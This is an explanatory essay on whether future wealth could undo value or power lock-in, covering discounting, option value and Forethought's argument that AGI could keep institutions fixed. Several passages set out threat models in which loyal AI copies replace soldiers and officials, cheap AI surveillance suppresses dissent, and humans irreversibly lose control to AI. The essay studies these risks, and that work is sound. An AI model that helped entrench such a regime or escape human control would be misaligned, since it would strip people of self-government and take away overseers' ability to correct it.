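# Value and Power Lock-in: Whether Later Wealth Could Reverse It

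## The case for leaving costs to richer descendants, and what lock-in means

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is an event after which some important feature of that future is far less open than before. That feature may be the aims of everyone who holds power (value lock-in) or who holds power, whatever their aims (power lock-in). People are interested in lock-in largely because of the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Such systems would not age, and their owners could copy them exactly, so an arrangement that relied on them might last longer than any government in history.

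Governments often have to weigh a cost today against a benefit that arrives decades later, and the usual economic method gives less weight to benefits for people who will be richer. If AGI makes future people vastly richer, this method seems to imply leaving them nearly every expensive problem. But that only works if someone later is able and willing to deal with those problems, and locking in a bad settlement of values or power might leave no one who is.

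### The Ramsey rule

The usual method goes back to a 1928 paper on saving by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, gives the rule as

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

The discount rate *r* is the percentage by which a unit of consumption counts for less with each year of delay. Consumption here includes what people buy and also things without a market price, such as clean air, for which economists estimate a price. The first term, *δ*, is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts well-being itself just because it comes later. *g* is the growth rate of average consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as its owner gets richer. If *η* is 1, a person twice as rich benefits half as much from the extra dollar; if *η* is 2, a quarter as much. The product *ηg* is the yearly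 rate at which growth reduces the value of an extra dollar. Discounting for this reason is called growth discounting, and the case for deferral rests mostly on it.

Suppose a town council can pay for drainage work this year that will spare each resident a $1,000 repair bill fifty years from now. If *δ* is zero, *η* is 1 and growth is 2% a year, residents in fifty years will be about 2.7 times as rich, so $1,000 will matter to them roughly as much as $370 matters to residents today. If the work costs more than $370 per resident, the council should leave the bill to the future. It can do this without being selfish, because it counts everybody's well-being equally and declines to take money from poorer people to give a smaller benefit to richer ones.

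Small differences in the inputs to the discount rate matter a great deal over long periods. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics used a rate of 1.4%, and the economist William Nordhaus used 5%. A century from now, $1,000 of damage counts for about $250 today at Stern's rate and less than $8 at Nordhaus's. Greaves attributes almost all of their disagreement over how much to spend on the climate to this gap. Pure time preference supplies only 0.1 points of Stern's rate and one point of Nordhaus's, though it gets most of the philosophical attention because many people think it unfair to value someone's well-being less for living later. Growth supplies the rest, so someone who sets *δ* to zero on grounds of fairness still discounts.

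### What very fast growth does to the rule

Forecasts of how AI will affect growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios ranging from a gain of about 0.12% a year for a decade, to growth that climbs to 18% a year by 2045, to the 30% a year or more that the AI investor and essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks possible. Economists have not settled which end of this range is more likely. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes recent work by Charles Jones, who contrasts explosive growth with growth held back by bottlenecks, and by Tom Davidson, who finds that automated AI research produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions. But the argument for deferral can be conditional, holding only that costs should be left to later generations if growth is that fast.

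At 18% growth, the town's residents would be about 3,900 times as rich after fifty years, and the $1,000 repair would count as much as 25 cents does today. At 30%, it would count as much as a fifth of a cent. The result doesn't depend on the example's round numbers. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) gives a *δ* of 0.20% and an *η* of 1.24 as the values that produce a near-term discount rate of 2%. With 30% growth, the same formula gives an *r* above 37%. This is a fair use of the method, which lets the rate change with the growth forecast.

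Bond yields may be a poor check on such a rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued in *AGI and the EMH* that expectations of advanced AI should raise long-term real interest rates. Since rates over 30 to 50 years were low, they concluded that either advanced AI was far off or the market was badly wrong. But in one version of a newer model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Low yields therefore would not refute the case for deferral, which depends on how rich the people who pay will be. A more serious difficulty is that the standard formula, as Greaves stresses, treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich. If most of the gains from AI went to a few owners, average growth would badly overstate how easily anyone else could pay.

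The best case for deferral adds to the arithmetic the claim that rich people tend to choose safety. It starts from the oddity of asking people today to make large sacrifices for descendants who will be better off. By a calculation of Kenneth Arrow's that Greaves reports, a society that set *δ* to zero might, on assumptions that look plausible, have to save more than two thirds of its income. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a planner who decides at each moment what share *x* of the consumption that technology makes possible, *A*, people will enjoy. The rest goes on protection against existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. The annual chance of catastrophe is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β, where β > α > 0, so better technology raises the risk and giving up consumption lowers it. While people are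 poor, every unit of consumption matters a lot, so the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. Later, an extra unit hardly matters and there is a more valuable future to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share and the risk eventually falls. It falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *η* is above 1, so the parameter behind growth discounting also drives spending on safety. In a simulation with *η* at 1.5, growth at 2% and a present risk of 0.1% a year, the risk starts to fall about 25 years from now and humanity has roughly a 65% chance of lasting survival. A ten-year leap forward in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points to that chance.

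This is a strong argument, and the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* extends it, concluding that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. That result assumes optimal policy, and the paper concedes that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse it. The paper also finds that faster progress may raise or lower total risk when the danger lies in developing a technology rather than in having it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI. Keeping a model of given ability in use adds risk every month, whereas training a stronger one adds risk with each step, however slowly the steps come. Hurrying through the risky period does not by itself reduce the second kind of risk. The catastrophe Gan considers is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which would be a lock-in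 of power.

The model also assumes that the planner always keeps the power to act and always wants to avert the catastrophe, so it leaves out the case where the person in charge is the problem. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) points out that a very rich society could also afford to make its arrangements permanent, since nobody need give up a comfortable life to do so. It cites Aschenbrenner's own reasoning about wealth and safety in support. Rich rulers can buy protection against being replaced as well as against asteroids and engineered plagues.

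### Three definitions of lock-in

The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh said in a lecture that "most of economics is about recoverable mistakes" (*The economics of human extinction*, Australian Treasury, 2026). Recessions end and parliaments repeal bad laws. He contrasted such mistakes with extinction, which leaves no later generation to repair the damage, though he allowed that a catastrophe that permanently prevented recovery could belong in the same category. Lock-in differs from extinction in that the people who live with it may be numerous and extremely rich.

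Writers disagree about how to define lock-in, and one example shows most of the disagreement. Suppose nine rulers govern the whole world. They could restore free elections tomorrow by a simple vote, and nobody would stop them, but they never will, because each of them likes things as they are and always will. Is their world locked in?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the most intuitive definition of lock-in, which is that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". This fits a population with no means of resisting its government, or settlers scattered so far apart that they can never again act together. It gives no clear answer in the case of the nine rulers, because change is impossible for their subjects but easy for the rulers themselves. Finnveden and colleagues reject the definition for this reason. Applying it requires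 specifying whose options count, which becomes very hard when a society contains AI systems designed to dislike certain changes, because it is unclear whether such a system is able to make a change it will always refuse to make.

Their own definition uses probability instead of ability. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards. The probabilities are those of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but must still treat the weather as chance. The nine rulers' rise to power clearly counts, because it left hardly any of the many forms of government that had been possible. Extinction counts too. Lock-in need not be eternal. For values, they accept an arrangement that lasts millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

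They admit that the definition doesn't capture how a society came to settle down. A society might rashly freeze somebody's current best guess about how people should live, or it might have reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it would still listen to a good argument. Uncertainty is low in both cases, but the difference matters greatly for repair, because the second society would presumably correct a mistake if someone found one.

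The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that it suggests a state nobody can escape, when in some of the central cases people could change course but won't. It also suggests an unchanging state, whereas a society might swing between boom and bust forever. Similarly, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, it might then change its form of government many times, yet its original victory would still affect how good a future to expect. There is also no clear threshold for how much uncertainty must fall to count as lock-in.

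MacAskill therefore prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, if it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how valuable we should expect even the distant future to be. The case of the nine rulers meets these conditions. So does that of a world dictator who might one day give up power or reconsider, though here the two approaches can give different results. The dictator leaves the range of possible futures fairly wide, so uncertainty may not have fallen much. MacAskill still counts the takeover as persistent path-dependence because dictators tend to entrench themselves and seldom have to face opposing arguments, which makes a good future less likely.

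Persistent path-dependence is broad enough to include changes that later people might still reverse. For questions about repair, the fall in uncertainty is a more useful test, as long as one also asks who is left to make the repair. The nine rulers could restore elections but don't want to, and their subjects, who do want elections, have no power to restore them. Making both groups a thousand times richer would not obviously change the rulers' wishes or give their subjects that power.

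### Values, power and institutions

Value lock-in can begin with private choices. MacAskill imagines a religious believer who uses future technology to edit his own mind so that no evidence could ever shake his faith. One such person would change little, but if everyone with power did something similar, and they all settled on a narrow range of creeds, the result would be value lock-in, even if there were thousands of them competing fiercely with one another.

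Power lock-in fixes who is in control. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of him could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. Soviet politics changed when leaders died and others took over, but Stalin would have stayed in control permanently, even though his opinions might have drifted over the centuries.

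An institution can outlast its founders and their opinions. A dominant country might write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, store copies of that AGI in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors still followed the text. The constitution would stay the same even as officials were replaced and citizens changed their minds about nearly everything. Whether anyone could hold an AI system's aims fixed in this way is a separate technical question. Such a constitution could be good if it guaranteed that people kept deciding matters democratically, and Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming locked in later.

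Any of these could happen gradually. The leaders of a new world government might be secure for only ten years at first, then use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". It makes deferral riskier than it looks, because the last good chance to prevent an arrangement could pass while it still seemed temporary. A town that puts off its drainage work knows that its residents in fifty years will want dry cellars, but if values, power or institutions settle early and badly, it is uncertain whether anyone later will have both the means and the wish to undo the loss or fully make up for it.

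## Why growth discounting may not shrink a permanent loss

The town's repair bill was a fixed sum of money, and growth discounting greatly shrinks fixed sums. Many of the losses people fear from lock-in would not be fixed sums, and the size of the discount depends heavily on the form a loss takes.

Suppose a small group permanently seizes a country's government. Consumption per person then grows continuously at 30% a year for thirty years, making citizens about 8,100 times as rich as they are today. Let *η* be 1.5, and ignore *δ* for now. After adjusting for growth, the weight on a loss thirty years from now could be anything from roughly a millionth to more than 1, depending on what the group takes away.

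### A fixed sum, a fixed share and a separate good

If the group takes $1,000 a year from each citizen, the ordinary Ramsey rule applies and the discount rate is *δ* + *ηg*. With *η* at 1.5, the value of an extra dollar falls by a factor of 8,100^1.5, or about 730,000. Losing $1,000 will then matter as much to citizens as losing a seventh of a cent does now. It would be hard to justify spending anything today to prevent such a loss.

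A more realistic group would take a share of each citizen's consumption, say 5%. The sum it takes then grows at rate *g*, which offsets part of the discount and leaves a discount rate of *δ* + (*η* − 1)*g*. The growth weight is 8,100 divided by 730,000, or about 1/90, so losing 5% in thirty years is about a ninetieth as bad as losing 5% today. If *η* were 1, the two growth terms would cancel, and losing 5% would be equally bad for a billionaire and a bus driver.

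Now suppose the group leaves everyone's money alone but abolishes elections, and citizens value governing themselves for its own sake. Welfare in any year can be written as *u*(*c*) + *v*(*s*), where *c* is consumption and *s* is how much say citizens have over their laws. Losing that say lowers *v* by the same amount whether citizens are rich or poor, because *v* does not depend on *c*. The loss is therefore discounted at *δ* alone, with a growth weight of 1.

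Calculating in money gives the same answer. Willingness to pay is the most that someone would give up to keep a good, and for a small loss it equals the fall in *v* divided by the value of a dollar. Because growth reduces the value of a dollar at the rate *ηg*, willingness to pay rises at the same rate, which cancels the growth term in the discount rate. Suppose a citizen consumes $40,000 a year and would pay $4 a year to keep some minor right, such as a vote on local planning. Thirty years later, citizens consume $324 million each and would pay about $2.9 million for the same right. Discounting for growth divides that figure by 730,000, which brings it back to $4. Rising willingness to pay also leads the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model to spend more on safety as society gets richer.

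The British government already applies this reasoning to health. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a rate of 3.5% for most costs and benefits over the first thirty years, but 1.5% for effects on health and life. The Treasury leaves out the two percentage points for growth because an extra year of life is worth no less to people with higher incomes. In its tables, £1,000 of ordinary benefit in sixty years is worth £147 today, and £1,000 of health benefit is worth £436. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) would prefer to discount health at the ordinary rate and let the money value of health rise by about 2% a year. They say this makes no material difference to the result, though they also want the government to measure how fast willingness to pay for health rises with income.

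Treating a loss as a share of consumption can give a very different result from treating it as damage to a separate good. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (2011), the economist Martin Weitzman asked what share of today's consumption people should give up to prevent 4°C of warming 150 years from now. He assumed growth of 2%, an *η* of 2 and a *δ* of zero. If warming destroys a share of consumption, for instance by making food more expensive, the answer is 0.4%. If it does separate damage to things like health and biodiversity, the answer is 7.5%. Both versions assume the same harm at today's level of wealth and differ only as people get richer. Weitzman didn't claim to know which was right, and he thought it hard to argue strongly for either from basic principles.

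Treating self-government as a separate good has odd consequences at very high wealth. A citizen who would give up 1% of consumption today to keep it would give up about 53% after thirty years of growth at 30% a year. That may seem too much, although Weitzman thought it might be odder if a rich world were willing to sacrifice no larger a share than a poor one. Compensation also gets harder, because when *η* is above 1, consumption can provide only a limited amount of welfare, and extremely rich people are already close to that limit. Someone who would give up 3% of consumption today to keep self-government would accept about 3.1% more consumption as full compensation for losing it. Thirty years later, no amount of extra consumption would be enough, and only regaining self-government would fully make up for the loss.

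A growth weight of 1 means only that growth doesn't make a loss smaller. The loss could still be small, and these citizens might still be much better off than anyone alive today. But a modest loss can add up if it recurs every year. Suppose growth continued at 30% a year forever and *δ* were 0.1%, the value used in Stern's review. Taking $1,000 from each citizen every year, forever, would then be about as bad as taking it for 2.2 years at today's level of wealth. Taking 5% of consumption forever would be as bad as taking it for 6.6 years at that level. Losing self-government forever would be as bad as losing it for a thousand years at that level, or somewhat less if we allow for the chance that the loss ends sooner.

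Without growth discounting, the result depends heavily on the rate of pure time preference, *δ*. Over 300 years, a loss of self-government would keep about three quarters of its original weight if *δ* is 0.1%, but only about a ninetieth if *δ* is 1.5%, the figure Weitzman gives for Nordhaus's 2008 climate model.

### Goods that money replaces poorly

Money can partly replace most goods. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one good replaces another. If the price of a good rises by 1% relative to everything else, people buy *σ*% less of it relative to everything else. A high *σ* means other things are close substitutes for the good.

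A standard welfare function with a constant *σ* is

*U* = [(1 − *γ*)*C*^(1−1/*σ*) + *γE*^(1−1/*σ*)]^((1−*η*)*σ*/(*σ*−1)) / (1 − *η*)

where *C* is consumption, *E* is the other good and *γ* sets how much *E* matters. In 2008, Sterner and Persson, in *An Even Sterner Review*, used this function for climate damage, with *E* standing for what people get from nature. It can equally stand for self-government. The price of *E*, in units of consumption, is the welfare from a little more *E* divided by the welfare from a little more *C*. Most of the expression cancels in that division, leaving

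price of *E* = [*γ*/(1 − *γ*)] × (*C*/*E*)^(1/*σ*)

If consumption grows at *g*<sub>C</sub> and the good at *g*<sub>E</sub>, the ratio *C*/*E* grows at the difference between them, so the price grows at

(*g*<sub>C</sub> − *g*<sub>E</sub>)/*σ*

This is the relative-price effect. *Discounting and Relative Prices* (Hoel and Sterner, 2006) derives it and subtracts it from the discount rate. For a good that stays constant in supply and makes up a small part of welfare, the net rate is about *δ* + *ηg* − *g*/*σ*.

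This formula covers all the earlier results. A fixed sum of money corresponds to an infinite *σ*, since one dollar perfectly replaces another. A *σ* of 1 gives the rate for a fixed share. A *σ* of 1/*η*, which is two thirds in the takeover example, gives the rate for a separate good. Weitzman noticed that *σ* equaled 1/*η* in Sterner and Persson's work, where *η* was 2 and *σ* was one half.

If *σ* is lower still, growth makes the loss count for more. At a *σ* of 0.5, the price of self-government would at first rise by 60% a year, compared with a growth discount of 45%. That can't continue for long, because self-government soon accounts for nearly all the value of what people have, and further increases in consumption then hardly affect how much they want it. If self-government starts at a tenth of that value, the weight on a small loss of it is about 3 after thirty years.

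| What citizens lose | Yearly discount rate | Growth weight after thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum of consumption | *δ* + *ηg* | about 1/730,000 |
| A fixed share of consumption | *δ* + (*η* − 1)*g* | about 1/90 |
| A separate good, added to consumption in the welfare function | *δ* | 1 |
| Part of a good that wealth replaces poorly (*σ* = 0.5) | at first, *δ* + *ηg* − *g*/*σ* | about 3 |

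Other goods are poor substitutes for food. Sterner and Persson cite a figure of 24% for agriculture's share of world output, but losing half of all food would cost far more than 12% of output, because hungry people would bid up the price of what remained. Rising relative prices can offset much of the discount rate even at ordinary growth rates. With growth at 2.5%, *δ* at 1% and *η* at 1.5, the usual discount rate is 4.75%. Hoel and Sterner calculate that, for an environmental good in constant supply that starts at a tenth of total value, the net rate averages 2.1% over a century if *σ* is 1 and only 0.1% if *σ* is 0.5.

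Sterner and Persson added the effect of changing relative prices to Nordhaus's climate model, keeping his high discount rate and setting *σ* at 0.5. The model's best policy then held carbon dioxide to about 450 parts per million in 2100, instead of letting it pass 600. Stern's much lower discount rate gave a similar result without any change in relative prices. When Sterner and Persson raised *σ* to 1, the effect almost disappeared.

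The growth discount applies again if wealth is a good substitute for what people have lost. Suppose two citizens live in a country that has stopped holding elections. One valued elections because they kept taxes low and hospitals open, so 8,100 times her old income largely makes up for losing them. The other wanted a say in how his country was run, and more wealth doesn't give him that.

The available measurements mostly concern nature, and they suggest that substitution is fairly easy. In the welfare function above, a 1% rise in income raises willingness to pay by 1/*σ* percent, so researchers can estimate *σ* by surveying rich and poor people. *Limits to substitution between ecosystem services and manufactured goods* (Drupp, 2016) applied this method to 18 valuation studies and estimated an average *σ* of about 2. *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel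 and colleagues, 2024) reports that in such studies willingness to pay rises by roughly 0.4% to 0.8% for each 1% of income, while some experts use figures as high as 2%. The paper recommends that governments assume 1%. If self-government were as easy to substitute for as the valuation studies suggest nature is, the growth weight on losing it would be between about 1/20,000 and 1/540, which would restore most of the case for deferral.

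There are reasons to doubt that it would. The people in these studies differ in income by far less than a factor of 8,100, and the studies cover small changes in things like forests and water. Substitution gets harder as a good runs out. Drupp assumes that people need 15% of today's ecosystem services to subsist, and finds that as the services decline, *σ* falls from 2 to 1.56 after 150 years and 0.66 after 300. A permanent takeover could remove nearly all of a country's self-government in a week. Sterner and Persson add that when people lose several things at once, the ones that are hardest to replace dominate the total. They also think it reasonable to assume that wealth is a very poor substitute for avoiding resource wars and mass displacement, which are closer to politics than most of what this literature covers. Still, a weight of 1 for self-government rests on a judgement about what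 people value rather than on a measurement.

For things that consumption cannot replace at all, Freeman and Groom suggest that the government could decide how much to preserve and then value them at the cost of meeting that target, as it already does with carbon emissions.

### What repair would take

This argument assumes that the loss persists. If citizens thirty years from now could buy self-government back, they would lose only the years spent without it and the purchase price. The price is a fixed sum, so the discount rate on it is *δ* + *ηg*, and for people 8,100 times as rich it might be trivial. The case for deferral therefore depends on how likely repair is. Repair must be technically possible, and someone with resources must want it. Those in control must be willing to sell, unless someone can overrule them, and the parties need a way to enforce the bargain.

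Growth helps most when the obstacle is technical. A rich society can dig better drains, clean a poisoned river and perhaps reconstruct a language from a few old recordings, though it can't recover testimony that nobody wrote down. But lock-in of values or power can happen without destroying anything that technology would have to restore. The nine rulers could organise an election within months, but they refuse to hold one.

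Value lock-in may remove the desire to repair the loss. If everyone with resources has the aims that caused it, they can become 8,100 times as rich and spend nothing on repairing it. If a dissenting minority still has some money, the others may refuse any payment to change the arrangement because they regard it as sacred.

It also undermines the method of valuing the loss. Willingness to pay for self-government rises with income only if people still care about self-government. Citizens who grew up thinking elections were pointless would pay nothing for them, and an economist who surveyed them would find no loss. Anyone who thinks self-government is good only for people who want it can accept this result. Others will say these citizens have lost something valuable and can no longer notice the loss. This disagreement is about what makes a life go well, so choosing a different discount rate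 won't settle it.

Under power lock-in, millions of people may want repair, and some of them may be rich, but they would have to buy it from whoever controls the army. Those rulers can confiscate their subjects' money without giving anything in return, so whether they would sell depends on whether their subjects can offer something the rulers can't take by force.

Even rulers who were willing to sell would have trouble making a deal. Suppose they agree to hold free elections in exchange for a trillion dollars. If they are paid first, they can keep the money and cancel the elections. If they hold the elections first, the new government can refuse to pay, or put them on trial. An outside guarantor could solve this only if it had enough power to hold the rulers to their word, and after a complete lock-in of power, nobody outside the ruling group does.

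All of the conditions have to hold at once. If each independently had a 90% chance, the chance of repair would be only about 66%. But the conditions are probably connected. For example, rulers who control schools and the media can gradually reduce the number of people who want anything repaired.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Freeman and Groom recommend real-options methods rather than standard discounting for irreversible changes, and they give extinction and lock-in as examples. These methods put a value on being able to decide later. The idea entered environmental economics in 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that people could develop now or later but could never restore. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, they have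 a reason to leave it alone for now, even if they don't mind taking risks. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

Suppose a country is considering whether to give an AI system permanent authority to enforce a constitution based on the moral views that most citizens hold today. Settling the matter now would end some harmful disputes, which adds 2 points of welfare in the first of two periods. By the second period, citizens will have learned whether their views were sound, with an even chance of either answer. The settlement adds 20 points in that period if the views were sound and subtracts 16 if they weren't. Leaving the matter open adds zero points in either period.

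The expected value of settling now is 2 + ½(20) − ½(16), or 4 points. That is better than never settling, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favors going ahead. But the country could also wait, give up the 2 points, and settle only if its views turn out to be sound. The expected value of waiting is ½(20), or 10 points. That is 6 points better than settling now, so the country should be willing to accept a further loss of up to 6 points to keep the choice open.

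Waiting is better than settling now only because citizens learn. If they would know no more in the second period than they do now, waiting would be worth at most 2 points, which they would get by settling later without knowing whether it was a mistake. Learning raises the value of waiting from 2 to 10, so the quasi-option value is 8 points. Writers on investment usually use "option value" to mean the 6-point advantage of waiting over settling. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) discusses how the two ideas are related.

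Suppose, in the same example, that if the settlement proves a mistake, there is a probability *q* that citizens can undo it at the start of the second period, at a cost too small for them to notice. Settling now is then worth 4 + 8*q* points, which is more than the 10 points from waiting only if *q* is above 75%. If repair depends on four independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met, *q* is about 66%, and the country should still wait. If the settlement also fixed its citizens' values, they might never recognise the mistake, and *q* could be close to zero however rich they became.

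The example assumes that the country must settle either completely or not at all. When people can commit partially, the argument for caution is less general. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to let consumption vary over time.

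Delaying a commitment may also require the country to spend money now to keep its choice open, for instance on courts and inspectors who can stop officials from handing over authority early. If it leaves that expense to its richer descendants, the choice may be gone before they can pay.

Waiting can also be risky. Suppose there is a probability *k* that, while the country waits, a rival imposes its own permanent settlement and the country loses 16 points in the second period. Waiting is then worth 10 − 26*k* points. If repair is impossible and settling now is worth 4 points, the country does better to settle once *k* is above about 23%, even though it has an even chance of locking in a mistake.

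## The view that AI could hold values and institutions fixed

Repair would be easier to count on if bad settlements tended to collapse on their own, as they have in the past. Hitler's Reich, which he planned to last a thousand years, fell after twelve when it lost a world war. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove most of the causes that ended such regimes. Riedel, who co-wrote it, had earlier reviewed the arguments on whether an AGI could fix its own goals permanently in *Value lock-in notes* (2021).

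Finnveden and colleagues argue that people could preserve a detailed record of many different sets of values without losing any information, and could build institutions out of AGI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up and armed such an institution, they argue, it could last for at least millions of years. They contrast this with the views that evolution will push intelligent life towards whatever reproduces fastest and that moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal. They think many different futures could become stable, so early events may decide which one happens.

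These claims are about what is feasible more than what anybody would do, and they are compatible with almost nobody wanting an institution that its own founders couldn't change later. They also depend on two large assumptions. The first is that people can align AGI, meaning get it to pursue the goals they intend. The second is that the institution is dominant, meaning it has uncontested military and economic superiority, at least for a while, and aims to keep it. How a group might gain that superiority is a separate question.

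### Storing values without loss

Constitutions and scriptures have influenced people for centuries after their writers died, partly because scribes and printers could copy them unchanged. But a text covers a limited range of questions. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about embryo research, because they didn't record enough of their views. An AGI could hold far more detail. Its designers could spend years explaining to it what a constitution is for and discussing thousands of borderline cases, so that it could judge new ones much as they would have. If it became possible to make a working digital copy of a person's brain (whole-brain emulation), later officials could put their questions to copies of the founders.

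The stored values could be good, bad or odd. Finnveden and colleagues mention a rule that people must decide matters democratically, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, and an instruction to do whatever some group of people would have wanted. They exclude a few values, such as those that are incompatible with being locked in.

An AI system is stored as a string of ones and zeros, and over time cosmic rays and failing hardware flip some of them. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. Suppose the copies are reset daily and each has a 1% chance of flipping on any day, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two flip on the same day, which has a chance of about 0.03%. With five copies the chance is 0.001%, and with seven it is 0.00003%.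 Each extra pair of copies takes the same amount of storage but makes an error about thirty times less likely.

More generally, if *p* is the small chance that one copy flips and there are 2*m* − 1 copies, the chance of a wrong majority is roughly *K* × *p*^*m*, where *K* is the number of ways to choose *m* copies out of 2*m* − 1. The error rate therefore falls exponentially as copies are added. A similar method protects calculations. Several machines perform each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. A calculation of *w* steps then takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even when *w* is very large.

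In the online discussion of Forethought's report, Philip Trammell, the economist whose growth model appeared earlier, asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden used a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10^−11 flips per bit per day. At that rate, an unprotected bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. With three copies of each bit and a daily reset, about two million of the petabyte's 8 × 10^15 bits would still go wrong. With five copies, there is a 99.99% chance that none would.

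Majority voting doesn't help if a fire destroys all five copies at once, so Finnveden also assumed five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any day, and the others restore it within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one site will be working at all times for a billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites means that one petabyte of data takes up 25 petabytes of storage. Trammell wondered whether a society that gave 96% of its storage to backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would need so much protection.

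The calculation assumes that people or machines will keep replacing worn-out hardware and that errors are independent. A world war or a faulty software update sent to every site could break the second assumption. Redundancy also doesn't protect against someone with the authority to rewrite every copy, and it preserves a founder's mistakes along with everything else.

### Replacing the people a regime depends on

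Even a perfectly preserved constitution needs people to carry it out, and they die, change their minds and change sides. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer, presumably because most would soon have lost power in some other way. If so, abolishing death would do little unless something also protected rulers from rebellion and invasion.

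AGI staff could protect a regime from several of these dangers at once. They wouldn't age, and if an accident or assassin destroyed one, a stored copy could replace it. Rulers today also need soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and many coups succeed because some of these people join in or decline to intervene. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did all these jobs, the regime wouldn't depend on people who might betray it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that a regime could take a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Its officials would then have the same loyalties in 3000 as in 2100.

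An uprising with no help from inside would have to defeat an army that never deserted, and it would be hard to organise in secret. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a human-level AI watches each person all the time. Economic growth would make this kind of repression cheap, just as it would make repair cheap. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. In the earlier takeover example, citizens consumed $324 million each after thirty years of very fast growth, so watching them at that price would cost about 0.03% of their consumption.

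They think a dominant institution could manage with much less surveillance. It would mainly have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or a rival force, and from settling parts of space it didn't control. It might not need to control what people thought, since critics with no means of fighting couldn't overthrow it. It could also let citizens vote to change its policies while preventing them from changing anything by force.

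All this depends on alignment, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires only a relatively easy form of alignment. Human-level AGI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban unaligned competitors, which would give it time to use slow and expensive methods, such as studying the inner workings of a single model for years. The AGI's values would also need to match the founders' only approximately. Founders who expected each human generation to pass on their values imperfectly might prefer to hand them over imperfectly once, to an AGI that would never have to pass them on again.

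Finnveden and his colleagues suspect that people could solve this version of the alignment problem with enough time and effort, though they don't say that anyone will. A reader objected that many people who worry about AI expect alignment to fail. Finnveden replied that such people mostly doubt it will succeed in time and don't think it is impossible in principle. If it did fail, he and his colleagues would expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, which would hardly improve the chances of later repair.

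### Asking the founders what they meant

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* sets out how the AI-enforced constitution described earlier could work. The AGI might run the country itself, or the country could build all its military and police systems to obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and stop anyone from building disloyal systems. MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

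Suppose the constitution forbids cruel punishment, and three centuries later a court orders that a digital mind be run so slowly that all its friends will be gone before it finishes speaking a sentence. The founders never considered whether such a punishment is cruel. The institution could start up several unchanged copies of the original AGI, explain digital minds to each in a different way, and let them discuss the case, then vote. Finnveden and colleagues would also let some copies decide what to tell the others, because a biased briefing could determine the answer.

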